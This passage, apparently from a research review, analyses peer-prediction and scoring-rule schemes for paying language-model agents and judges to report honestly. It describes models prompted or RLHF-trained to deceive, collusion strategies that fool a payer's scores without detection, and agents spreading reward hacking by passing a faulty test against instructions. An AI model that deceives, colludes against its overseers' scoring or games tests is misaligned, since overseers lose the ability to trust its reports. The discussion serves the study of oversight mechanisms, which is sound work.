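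This makes sense if the predictor understands the testimony well enough to use it. A 135M model can hardly follow a difficult derivation, but it can copy equations and intermediate numbers. If the source's solution shares these with the target's, even a very weak model will predict the target's text more easily. Two correct solutions would usually overlap more than a correct one and a fabricated one. Mixing model families rules out a shared writing style as the explanation, but not this kind of overlap. This matters when the scores are used as rewards, because an agent could produce overlapping text on purpose.

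Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores for individual answers correlated with correctness, using four participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A strong predictor's scores became misleading, rather than uninformative as the juror comparison implies.

| size of scoring model | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as predictor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
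| as quality judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7B predictor, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones. One possible reason is that a strong predictor already assigns high probability to the correct answer, so a correct source adds little information. A wrong answer may indicate that the question is hard and that the target has probably made a mistake too.

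Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That explains only part of the shortfall, and it can't explain a negative correlation. If half the answers are correct and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that separated correct from wrong answers perfectly could still reach 0.80. If scores are equally spread within the two groups, a correlation of 0.19 means that a correct answer outscores a wrong one about 61% of the time, and −0.16 means about 41%.

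Three of the four participants were smaller than the 7B predictor, so these figures don't contradict the claim that weak models can oversee strong ones. They show that a payer can't choose a predictor by size without knowing how it compares with the agents. Asking the 7B model for a verdict worked better than using any of the predictors, so a payer who trusts such a model should probably use it as a judge, at least for agents in this size range that aren't trying to fool it. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This makes the method practical, but it requires the payer to know some of the answers.

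How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy in each domain and found an overall correlation of 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The reported counts add up to 255, or three models times 85 domains, so each data point is one model's average in one domain. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between subjects rather than between models, if answers on easy topics are also easy to predict. Someone using the scores to choose a model needs them to reflect differences between models. Qiu and colleagues did find that models with higher average scores also tended to be more accurate.

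They also found that resistance to deception varied by domain, and they suggest that it tends to be higher in scientific subjects because models' priors differ less there. The copying explanation would also fit, since two good solutions to an equation share more text than two good essays on a novel. Under either explanation, reviewing a mathematical proof is one of the more favourable cases.

### Deception that a model learned by itself

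A model told to lie in every answer may be easier to catch than one that lies only when it expects to benefit, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters approve of. MisleadLM learned to give misleading answers without being told to, because raters accepted them. The honest counterpart was Llama 2 7B, the model MisleadLM was trained from. Weak predictors again told honest and deceptive answers apart, and the inverse scaling trend was similar.

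This is better evidence than the prompted experiments, but it comes from a single 7B model, and MisleadLM had learned to fool people rather than predictors. Training an agent on these scores would reward it for learning what makes a peer's answer easier to predict, and none of the deceptive models in the evaluation had been trained on them.

### Training a model out of deception

The training experiment came closer to testing this. Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, and trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They also had four copies of the original model answer each question, one of them told to deceive, and scored the answers with the 135M predictor. They paired the highest-scoring answer to a question with the lowest-scoring one, and used 120,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour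 the better answer in each pair.

The table gives the best recovery for three deceptively trained versions of the model.

| accuracy after deceptive training | accuracy after peer-prediction training | share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the lost accuracy, though it was closer to half in two of the three cases. The result is still striking because the predictor was about 60 times smaller than the model it helped train. Training on a judge's grades recovered less of the lost accuracy, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

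That last comparison is surprising, because the 7B judge had been much better than the 135M predictor at identifying correct answers (0.24 against 0.10). This may be because three honest participants faced one deceptive participant in the training data, so a score could produce useful pairs just by ranking the deceptive answer last. Peer prediction may be better at detecting a deliberate lie than at telling a correct answer from an honest mistake. The judge also graded in whole numbers from 1 to 10, which makes ties likely. Comparing two answers directly might have produced better pairs.

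The same training had little effect on the original Llama model, so it seems to have undone some of the damage from deceptive training without making an ordinary model more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the predictor scored a fixed set of answers before DPO began, and the model never got to submit new answers of its own and adjust to their scores. It could learn to exploit only the weaknesses in the predictor that already showed in the fixed set, so the experiment gives little evidence about what an agent would find if it searched for more.

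### Evidence from newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and none of the predictors or judges had more than 7 billion parameters. There seems to be no published replication with newer or larger models. Far better judges are available today than any that Qiu and colleagues tested, and nobody has shown whether peer prediction has the same advantage when a strong model oversees a much stronger one. Parameter counts are also a crude measure of the gap in ability between two models, since newer models can do more at the same size.

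The closest independent evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that GEM, which uses the same formula, was more robust to rewording than four more recent judges. Their study didn't vary the gap between predictor and agents, so it supports the general method but not inverse scaling.

Two other studies use related ideas for training, though neither relies on a small outside predictor to score stronger models. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn and measure how informative each response is about their combined answer, which then serves as the training target. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to discourage models from simply agreeing with the user.

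## Can the judges be rewarded for honest verdicts?

Every information score depends on a model that reads the reports, and the proofs assume that this model behaves as intended. For example, the equilibrium that Qiu and colleagues prove includes predictors that state their real probabilities. A payer could try to secure this behavior the same way as honest reviews, by treating the judging model as another agent with its own payout.

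### Paying a predictor for its forecasts

A predictor is the easiest model to pay, because the payer can check each forecast against the report the peer actually wrote. In Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, the predictor earns

log Pr(target | source) + log Pr(target),

where both terms are probabilities it gave to the answer the target submitted.

Each term is a logarithmic score, which is proper for any number of possible answers. Suppose the predictor believes that answer y has probability p(y) but states q(y). On average, the misstatement costs it

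Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)).

This loss is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1, the sum of p(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)) is at most the sum of q(y) − p(y), which is zero because p and q each sum to 1. The loss is zero only when q and p are the same.

The answers can be whole texts, since the predictor gives a probability for every token. Language models learn to maximise the same score in pretraining, so a payer with a collection of paired reviews could train a predictor on it with standard methods.

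The predictor's reward needs the plus sign because, if it were the difference between the two logarithms, as a source's reward is, the predictor would gain by understating the second probability, the baseline. In the running example, peers report "sound" 80% of the time. Putting the baseline at 50% would gain the predictor an extra 0.19 per proof, putting it at 10% would gain an extra 1.36, and still lower values would increase the gain without limit.

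Even with the right sign, the score rewards predicting what peers write rather than what is true. If peers regularly miss one kind of gap, a high-scoring predictor learns to expect them to miss it.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested such scores as rewards by training GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions about news events, with a separate run for each of five proper rules. Under the logarithmic rule, calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened) fell from 0.110 to 0.043 on new questions. Under a rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 50%, it fell only to 0.095. The same forecast earns the best expected score under all five rules, but with limited training, some rules bring a model closer to it than others.

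Many reinforcement learning methods divide the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which can also spoil a proper rule. Suppose the peer will report "sound" with probability 60%, and the model samples two forecasts, 60% and 85%. The 85% forecast scores 0.35 more if the peer reports "sound" and 0.98 less if the peer reports "flaw", so the honest forecast scores higher on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. Because "sound" is the more likely report, the 85% forecast then scores higher on average, and training favours exaggeration. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the rule's incentives.

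For judges that return only text, *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the quadratic rule is proper for confidence stated in words. A model fine-tuned with this rule does best by choosing the confidence level closest to its true chance of being correct.

### Paying an overseer for the information it certifies

In TVD-MI, a model judges whether two reports describe the same source. Robertson and Koyejo call this model the overseer and propose giving it a reward equal to the sum of all the agents' rewards. Its reward would then increase when it found more shared information, which seems to encourage it to exaggerate.

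If the payer computes the score from the overseer's answers about pairs whose origin the overseer doesn't know, the overseer can raise its expected payout only by answering better. On average, the score can't exceed the total variation distance between the reports, which is 0.08 in the running example.

That protection disappears if the overseer can influence the estimate in some other way. If file names or the order of the pairs reveal which pairs the payer shuffled, the overseer can score a perfect 1 without reading anything. If the overseer calculates its own error rates, it can report any number.

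Random error can also inflate the estimate. With 50 real and 50 shuffled pairs, a coin-flipping overseer's score has a standard deviation of 0.10. Someone who tries 20 useless prompts and keeps the best one would score about 0.19 on average, more than twice the information actually present. Robertson and Koyejo rule this out by requiring the overseer to fix its decision rule before seeing the sample. In practice, the payer would need fresh pairs after choosing the prompt.

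The overseer's honest opinion earns the highest score only if half the pairs are real. The score gives both error rates equal weight, so if 90% of the pairs were real, an overseer that sincerely thought nearly every pair was real would say yes more often than is best for its score.

The overseer gains from any overlap between reports, so it has no reason to discourage agents from padding their reviews with details of the source. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test how an overseer responds to this payout, because the models in their experiments had fixed weights.

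### Judges that score one another

A payer with several judges can score each one against the others. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), using models that check answers to exam questions. A generator model answers a batch of eight questions. Three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, mark every answer correct or incorrect. The payer then applies the determinant payment to each pair of judges.

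The judges then adjust their verdict probabilities by online mirror descent. For each question, this method multiplies the probability of a verdict by the exponential of a small step in the direction that raises the payment, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After ten rounds, the judges take a majority vote, and the generator earns a reward for matching it. The updates take less than 20 seconds because they change probabilities extracted from the models rather than the models' weights.

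The table compares the final vote with *generative ranking*, which picks the answer to which the models assign the highest probability, and with the best single judge before any updates. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| benchmark | generative ranking | best single judge before updates | majority vote after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.19 | 90.43 | 91.78 |
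| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.01 | 82.91 | 87.01 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 59.98 | 62.72 | 70.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.08 | 17.41 | 22.54 |

The gain over generative ranking is 10.8 points on MMLU and 4.5 on GPQA. But every method compared scored below 25% on GPQA, which is what blind guessing would get on its four-option questions. On ARC-Challenge, the gain is 10 points over generative ranking but only 4 over the best single judge.

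Individual judges changed much more than the best one did. A DeepSeek model rose from 57% to 86% on ARC-Challenge, and all three judges ended within about a point of one another. This is hard to call honesty, because in the theory a judge's private signal is its own opinion of the answer, so an honest judge would report that opinion and have nothing to correct. A judge that changes so many verdicts has either adopted its peers' opinions or failed to express its own at first. Chen and colleagues suggest some of both. The baselines don't include rewarding the same three judges for simple agreement, which would have shown how much the determinant rule contributed.

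Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, but the updates break the proof's assumptions. The proof requires each judge to use one strategy for all tasks, whereas the updates set separate probabilities for each question. It also assumes that the judges' signals, and their reports, are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models run separately, but models that run separately can still share errors learned from similar data. One of the judges is also the same Qwen model that generates the answers. After the first update, each judge's verdict on a question also depends on its peers' earlier verdicts on that question.

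They also claim that the updates converge to a unique equilibrium, but the determinant payment has several. If all the judges swap "correct" and "incorrect", they earn as much as honest judges. If every judge always says "correct", they all earn nothing, but none can earn more by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium can therefore be unique only near the honest strategy, and the proof does restrict the updates to that region. It also assumes that the payment is concave (curves downwards) there.

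The expected payment isn't concave, even when the judge is close to honest. Suppose a judge uses one strategy throughout, and honestly reports a "correct" signal with probability a and an "incorrect" signal with probability b. Its expected payment is then proportional to (a + b − 1)², which is convex everywhere.

In this simple case, the updates can still lead to honesty even if the judges don't start close to it. If a + b is above 1, the judge's verdicts carry some information and its labels are the right way round. Raising either probability then raises its payment, as long as its peers' verdicts are informative too. If a + b starts below 1, the same process leads the judge to swap the labels completely.

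### The truth serum on a panel of models

The Bayesian truth serum is another way to score a panel, because each judge can predict how the others will vote. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested this on 871 code-review items judged by four language models. Every variant was about one percentage point (about nine items) less accurate than a plain majority vote. The difference was small but statistically significant, and a smaller test on general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

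The serum did reduce calibration error, by 21 to 32% relative to majority vote. That is useful if the payer needs to know which verdicts to trust, but calibration error alone can mislead. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a judge that always states the overall average has no calibration error. If 80% of proofs are sound, a judge that gives every proof an 80% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding gaps. Liu thinks the serum moves judgments towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but also reduces accuracy. A proper score would show whether the better calibration was worth the lost accuracy, because it rewards information as well as calibration.

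Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to a poor fit between the theory and the judges. The models share much of their training data, so their errors aren't independent. They also aren't strategic agents, and the confidence they state is a sample of generated text rather than a settled belief. The small panel may matter too, because one vote among four judges changes the observed share by 25 percentage points, and the original serum was designed for large populations.

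Comparing actual answers with predicted ones may work better if the predictions don't come from the models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the models' answers to many questions to estimate how their answers are related, without knowing which are correct. It uses these estimates in a variant of the surprisingly popular rule, which it proves has an advantage over majority voting.

### Betting on a verdict

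Todasco and Silberrad (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested a more familiar incentive, betting. Three models predicted whether six others would correctly answer each of 100 maths and logic questions. In one condition they only made predictions, while in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction and won or lost the amount they bet.

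Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089, with nine runs in each condition). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 points with betting and 2.9 points without. Nearly half of the difference between those gains came from lower first-round accuracy in the betting condition.

The size of a bet said more about its reliability.

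| stake in LLMCoin | number of bets | correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The payoff didn't reward this pattern. A model that believes it is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 coins on average for each coin it stakes, so larger bets are better whenever p is above one half. To maximise its expected balance in a round, it should bet the maximum on its surest predictions for as long as its coins allow, and one coin on each of the others. The models spread their stakes much more evenly, apparently betting as cautious people do.

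The models in the comparison group never stated their confidence, so the experiment can't show whether betting revealed more than asking for a probability would have. Some of the pattern may also reflect easy cases, since four of the six models being predicted answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

### Whether a frozen judge has incentives

If a judge's weights are fixed and nobody tells it about a payout, changing the payout can't change its verdicts. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) notes that the theory is about agents who put effort into observing the world, form beliefs and decide whether to report them honestly. We can't assume that a pretrained model does any of these things.

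The formulas can still help to choose between answers. Goel divided the probability a model assigned to an answer after the question by the probability it assigned to the same answer after only a question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy by up to 24 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Used this way, the score is a measurement and gives the models no incentive. Any incentive falls on the people who choose the judge or write its prompt.

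A payer can also correct a frozen judge by adjusting its probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a two-parameter adjustment using 1,024 answers that they knew to be right or wrong. The adjustment didn't carry over fully to hard problems, where the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct but only 17% were.

A prompt can tell the judge about a reward, but models respond weakly to this. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering tips or making threats had no meaningful effect on benchmark performance. The judge can't tell from a vague promise of money which verdict would earn it, so a stated scoring rule is a better test.

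In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for declining to answer. A model should then answer only if its chance of being correct is above t, so it should decline more often as t rises. But across 12 versions of small open models, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of questions they declined by 5.5 percentage points. With t at 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that share from 20% to 91%. Even with this line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points.

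The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. This suggests that not knowing these probabilities, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns about for rules of this kind, doesn't fully explain the result.

Larger models had done little better in an earlier test. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of between 1 and 100 points. Most declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions, even at the highest penalty. These models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones that reason about their graders may respond more strongly to stated rewards or penalties.

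Training on the reward has a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, none for declining and a penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model declined 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. Prompts hadn't produced this response to the penalty in other models.

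But a reward that makes honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle and so scored zero. The version trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points under the penalty of 20, so the model could have learned a better strategy.

An honest equilibrium isn't enough to predict the effect of training either. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* models the responses sampled from one language model as strategic agents with a shared prior, and rewards them with the Bayesian truth serum. The share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. All four mechanisms the study compared have an honest equilibrium in theory, but only two reduced sycophancy. Both of those give higher rewards to rarer answers, which the paper tentatively suggests is the real cause of the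 reduction.

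## What happens when agents collude or make the same mistakes?

An equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover agents who stop reporting honestly together, or honest agents who are wrong about the same proofs. The table extends the running example to these cases. Each figure is a reviewer's average score per proof when both reviewers behave the same way. A frozen predictor is one whose probabilities still assume honest reports.

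| what both reviewers do | peer prediction with a known prior | log ratio from a frozen predictor | Shannon information in the actual reports | agreement minus chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report honestly | −0.473 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| always write "sound" | −0.163 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| always write "flaw" | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| report an irrelevant cue that splits the proofs evenly | −0.539 | 0.377 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
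| report honestly but make identical errors | −0.313 | 0.187 | 0.500 | 0.32 |

Every payout in the table has at least one row that beats independent honest work.

### Everyone writes the same label

An *uninformative equilibrium* is one in which reports don't depend on what the agents observed and nobody gains by deviating. Always writing "sound" under Miller and colleagues' payment is an example. Subtracting a baseline, as GEM does, removes this equilibrium's advantage over honesty only if the baseline follows what reviewers actually write. A frozen predictor still scores "flaw" as a rare and informative label, so two reviewers who write it on every proof earn ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.693 each time, 25 times the honest score. If the payer computes the score from the actual joint distribution of reports, constant labels earn nothing.

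Always writing "sound" is still an equilibrium, because a reviewer whose peer does so earns zero whatever they report. Waggoner and Chen (2014) show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that such equilibria are practically unavoidable. If reviewers had no signals, they would be playing an ordinary game of choosing labels. Any equilibrium of that game remains one when reviewers do have signals, because the peer ignores them. A payer can only make such equilibria unattractive.

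For a single proof, however, the least expensive way to make honesty an equilibrium is to pay only for unanimous agreement, as *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) proves. Unanimous agreement is also the easiest outcome for colluders to produce. Under the earlier scheme, which paid $500 for two "sound" labels and $2,000 for two "flaw" labels, honest reviewers average $500, while two who write "flaw" on everything collect $2,000 each.

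Their remedy is to hire at least four reviewers and pay each one only when exactly one of the others gives a different label. Suppose a reviewer who writes "sound" earns $1,000 if exactly two of the other three also wrote "sound", and one who writes "flaw" earns $2,000 if exactly two of them also wrote "flaw". With the error rates of the running example, a reviewer who found a flaw expects $540 for reporting honestly and $270 for lying. One who found nothing expects $247.50 for reporting honestly and $135 for lying. If all four write "sound", they earn nothing.

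At least four agents are needed because a rule that rewards honesty has to favour "flaw" at some number of "sound" labels among an agent's peers, and favour "sound" at some higher number. To discourage unanimity, the payer can't use zero or the total number of peers as either number. At least two numbers must therefore lie between those extremes, which takes three peers plus the agent being paid.

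Reviewers can still profit by colluding under this rule. Three reviewers who always write "sound" and a fourth who always writes "flaw" together earn $3,000 a proof, compared with $1,224 for four honest reviewers. The fourth earns next to nothing, so Jurca and Faltings expect that person to refuse unless the others can share the money. But reviewers who see many proofs can take turns as the odd one out instead, and each then averages $750 a proof. The payer can add a token reward for unanimity to give the odd one out a reason to join the majority, but a few cents won't matter much to someone who will earn $1,000 on each of the next three proofs.

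Jurca and Faltings also claim that one honest outsider among four is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three, but the example contradicts this. If three colluders always write "flaw", each receives $2,000 whenever the honest reviewer writes "sound", which happens on 80% of proofs. They average $1,600, and none of them gains by switching. Jurca and Faltings's earlier paper, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, states more cautiously that payments can make honesty a dominant strategy for colluders if the coalition is small enough and everyone else is honest.

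These results assume that colluders settle on a plan before they read the proof. If they coordinate after reading it, no reward can make honesty strictly better for all of them. Once a reviewer knows what the peers will write, the reward for each label is fixed, so the same label is best whatever the reviewer found.

### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Suppose two reviewers write "sound" for even-numbered submissions and "flaw" for odd-numbered ones. Their labels always match, and each label appears half the time, so the Shannon information is ln 2 = 0.693. The determinant of the joint probabilities is 0.25, compared with 0.04 for honest reports, and Kong's payment widens this difference by multiplying two such determinants. At the earlier rate of $62,500 a point, the pair would average $15,625 each for four proofs they hadn't read, compared with $400 each for honest reviewers who read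 them.

The data-processing inequality allows this because the submission number is a second link between the two reviewers' reports. The inequality limits what a reviewer can gain by altering their own signal only when that signal is the sole link between their report and the peer's. If we count the submission number as part of what each reviewer observes, the two reviewers share at least 0.693 nats of mutual information before they write anything, and the inequality allows them to report all of it. Honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy, because a reviewer whose peer reports the cue earns nothing from an honest label. It is still an equilibrium, because a reviewer who reports the cue while their peer is honest also earns nothing.

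A payer who knows that honest reviewers write "flaw" on only 20% of proofs would notice the even split. But the colluders could switch to a cue that marks 20% of the submissions, such as a number ending in 0 or 5. Their labels would then have the same joint distribution as those of two honest reviewers who make identical errors, and the last row of the table shows that such labels earn more than independent honest work under all four payouts.

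Even if the payer also knows that honest reviewers agree on only 76% of shared proofs, the colluders can match that rate. They treat the marked submissions as flawed and the rest as sound, then each adds errors of their own at the same rates as honest reviewers. No statistic computed from the labels can then tell them apart from honest reviewers. They earn no more than honest reviewers, but they don't read the proofs. To detect them, the payer needs information from outside the reports, such as the correct labels for a few proofs.

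Waggoner and Chen's theory explains why plain agreement favours such cues. Something is *common knowledge* between two agents if both know it whenever it holds, both know that both know it, and so on. They prove that paying for agreement always has an equilibrium in which both agents give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. Without assumptions about how the agents' signals are related, no payout can guarantee a more specific answer. In a game that rewards matching labels for pictures, a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the partner might not know the species. Similarly, two reviewers can both see a proof's number, length and title, but neither can be sure that the other noticed a subtle gap.

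In one of their examples, adapted here to proofs, 40% of the proofs are sound, 35% have a subtle flaw and 25% have an obvious one. Reviewer A catches every flaw but can't tell which ones reviewer B would catch, and B catches only the obvious ones. If B is honest, A expects B to write "sound" on 58% of the flawed proofs, so A does better to write "sound" on all of them. B's best response is then to write "sound" every time as well. As a result, both reviewers clear the 25% of proofs with flaws they both saw. Peer prediction can do better because it assumes more about how signals are related.

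If agents coordinate on a cue such as the submission number, a payer who scores free text can try to cancel it by showing it to the predictor in advance, as one variant of GEM does with a paper's abstract. Repeating the cue then adds nothing to the forecast. But this only cancels cues that the predictor can work out from the file. Stronger agents could coordinate on a cue that the predictor can't work out, such as whether a lemma still holds in a special case that doesn't affect the proof. The payer can't easily tell such a cue from a subtle gap in the proof, because both are facts about the file that the agents can establish and the predictor can't.

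### How many colluders it takes

Keeping peers secret makes it harder for two reviewers to collude. Suppose a share c of a large pool reports the even–odd cue, the rest are honest, and the payer draws each peer at random. Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, a colluder earns 50 cents when matched with another colluder and nothing when matched with an honest reviewer. An honest reviewer earns 8 cents with an honest peer and nothing with a colluder. Colluders therefore average 50 × c cents and honest reviewers average 8 × (1 − c) cents, so colluding pays better once c exceeds 8/58, or about 14%.

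One operator with many accounts could reach that share alone, so payers also limit duplicate identities. According to Jurca and Faltings's earlier paper, suitable payments can make honesty the most profitable plan for such an operator if everyone else reports honestly. Limiting duplicate accounts may not prevent coordination among language models, because a hundred unrelated customers might run the same model, and its copies could settle on the same cue without communicating. The extreme case is a model scored against itself in training.

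*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang et al., 2026) shows what happens when coordinated reports make up a large share of all reports. Its system pays people and organisations to run benchmarks on language models and report the scores. Each task has a fixed pool of 100 tokens, and evaluators receive more the closer their score is to the median. Before averaging the scores, the system discards any that are far from the median relative to the typical deviation.

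One experiment started with 100 real scores of one model on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and replaced some of them with a single inflated score. With 10% false reports, the average rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival at 72.46. With 50% false reports, the outlier filter kept all 50 of them and only 10 honest ones, so 83.3% of the retained reports were false. Identical reports move the median towards their value and shrink the typical deviation, which makes most honest reports look like outliers. The confidence interval narrowed as the estimate moved further from its original value.

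This was a simulation with a fixed number of false reports, and the two models were only about half a point apart, so a small distortion could reverse their order. The 83.3% is a share of reports, not of tokens. But the payout uses the same median, so it would also favour the coordinated score.

The system requires evaluators to deposit tokens, which raises the cost of holding many identities. They must also submit an encrypted commitment to their score before anyone reveals theirs, which prevents copying. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who agree on a false score beforehand can still satisfy both requirements.

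Qiu and colleagues tested their peer-prediction method on four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the predictor, deceivers outscored honest participants once there were two deceivers. With the much smaller SmolLM 360M, honest participants scored higher against one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed against three.

They also measured the incentive directly by comparing each participant's score with what it would have scored had it switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the 360M predictor, honesty scored higher on average in every mix of honest and deceptive participants. This is encouraging because it suggests that deception doesn't automatically score higher when most participants are deceptive.

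The two predictors differ in developer and training as well as size, so the comparison can't show that a smaller predictor resists collusion better. It also didn't test coordinated lying, because the deceptive copies had instructions to mislead but no agreement about what to say. If the copies all gave the same false answer, each answer would be easier to predict from the others and would probably score higher. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone.

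### Cheating that spreads without a plan

Collusion may not require an agreement if agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

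Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' code without any verdict on it. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after the same number of rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But Vaid didn't assign most of those neighbours at random, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying.

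In these experiments, no agent was rewarded based on a peer's report, and honest work could never pass the tests. Peer prediction does reward honesty, so agents may be less willing to copy each other under it. About 80% of the agents were instances of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tendency to copy varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

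The result means, though, that a payer needs to hide more than the identity of an agent's current peer. Every agent could learn the same profitable cue from a record of past reports and their scores, so that record would have to be private too. Keeping it private makes it harder for agents to build on one another's work, and it doesn't remove habits they already share from training.

### Honest agents with the same blind spots

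Two copies of a model might report honestly and still reach the same wrong conclusions. If they agree on every proof in the running example, the Shannon information between their reports rises from 0.028 to 0.500, even though each is only as accurate as before. The score measures everything the reports share, including errors. If one kind of model dominates the pool, a payer who ranks reviewers by score would favour those who make the majority's mistakes over an equally accurate reviewer whose errors are independent.

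Several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on another (13% by chance). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

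Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges, which chose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

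n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of judges with that correlation could carry more evidence than about 4.9 independent judges (1/ρ).

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Even a large panel of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two.

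The usual remedy is to mix different models, but models from different developers can still make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) added an auditor from Google's Gemma family to a system built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The auditor was expected to share fewer errors with the Qwen judge, but the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge had more similar errors than the two Qwen judges of different sizes.

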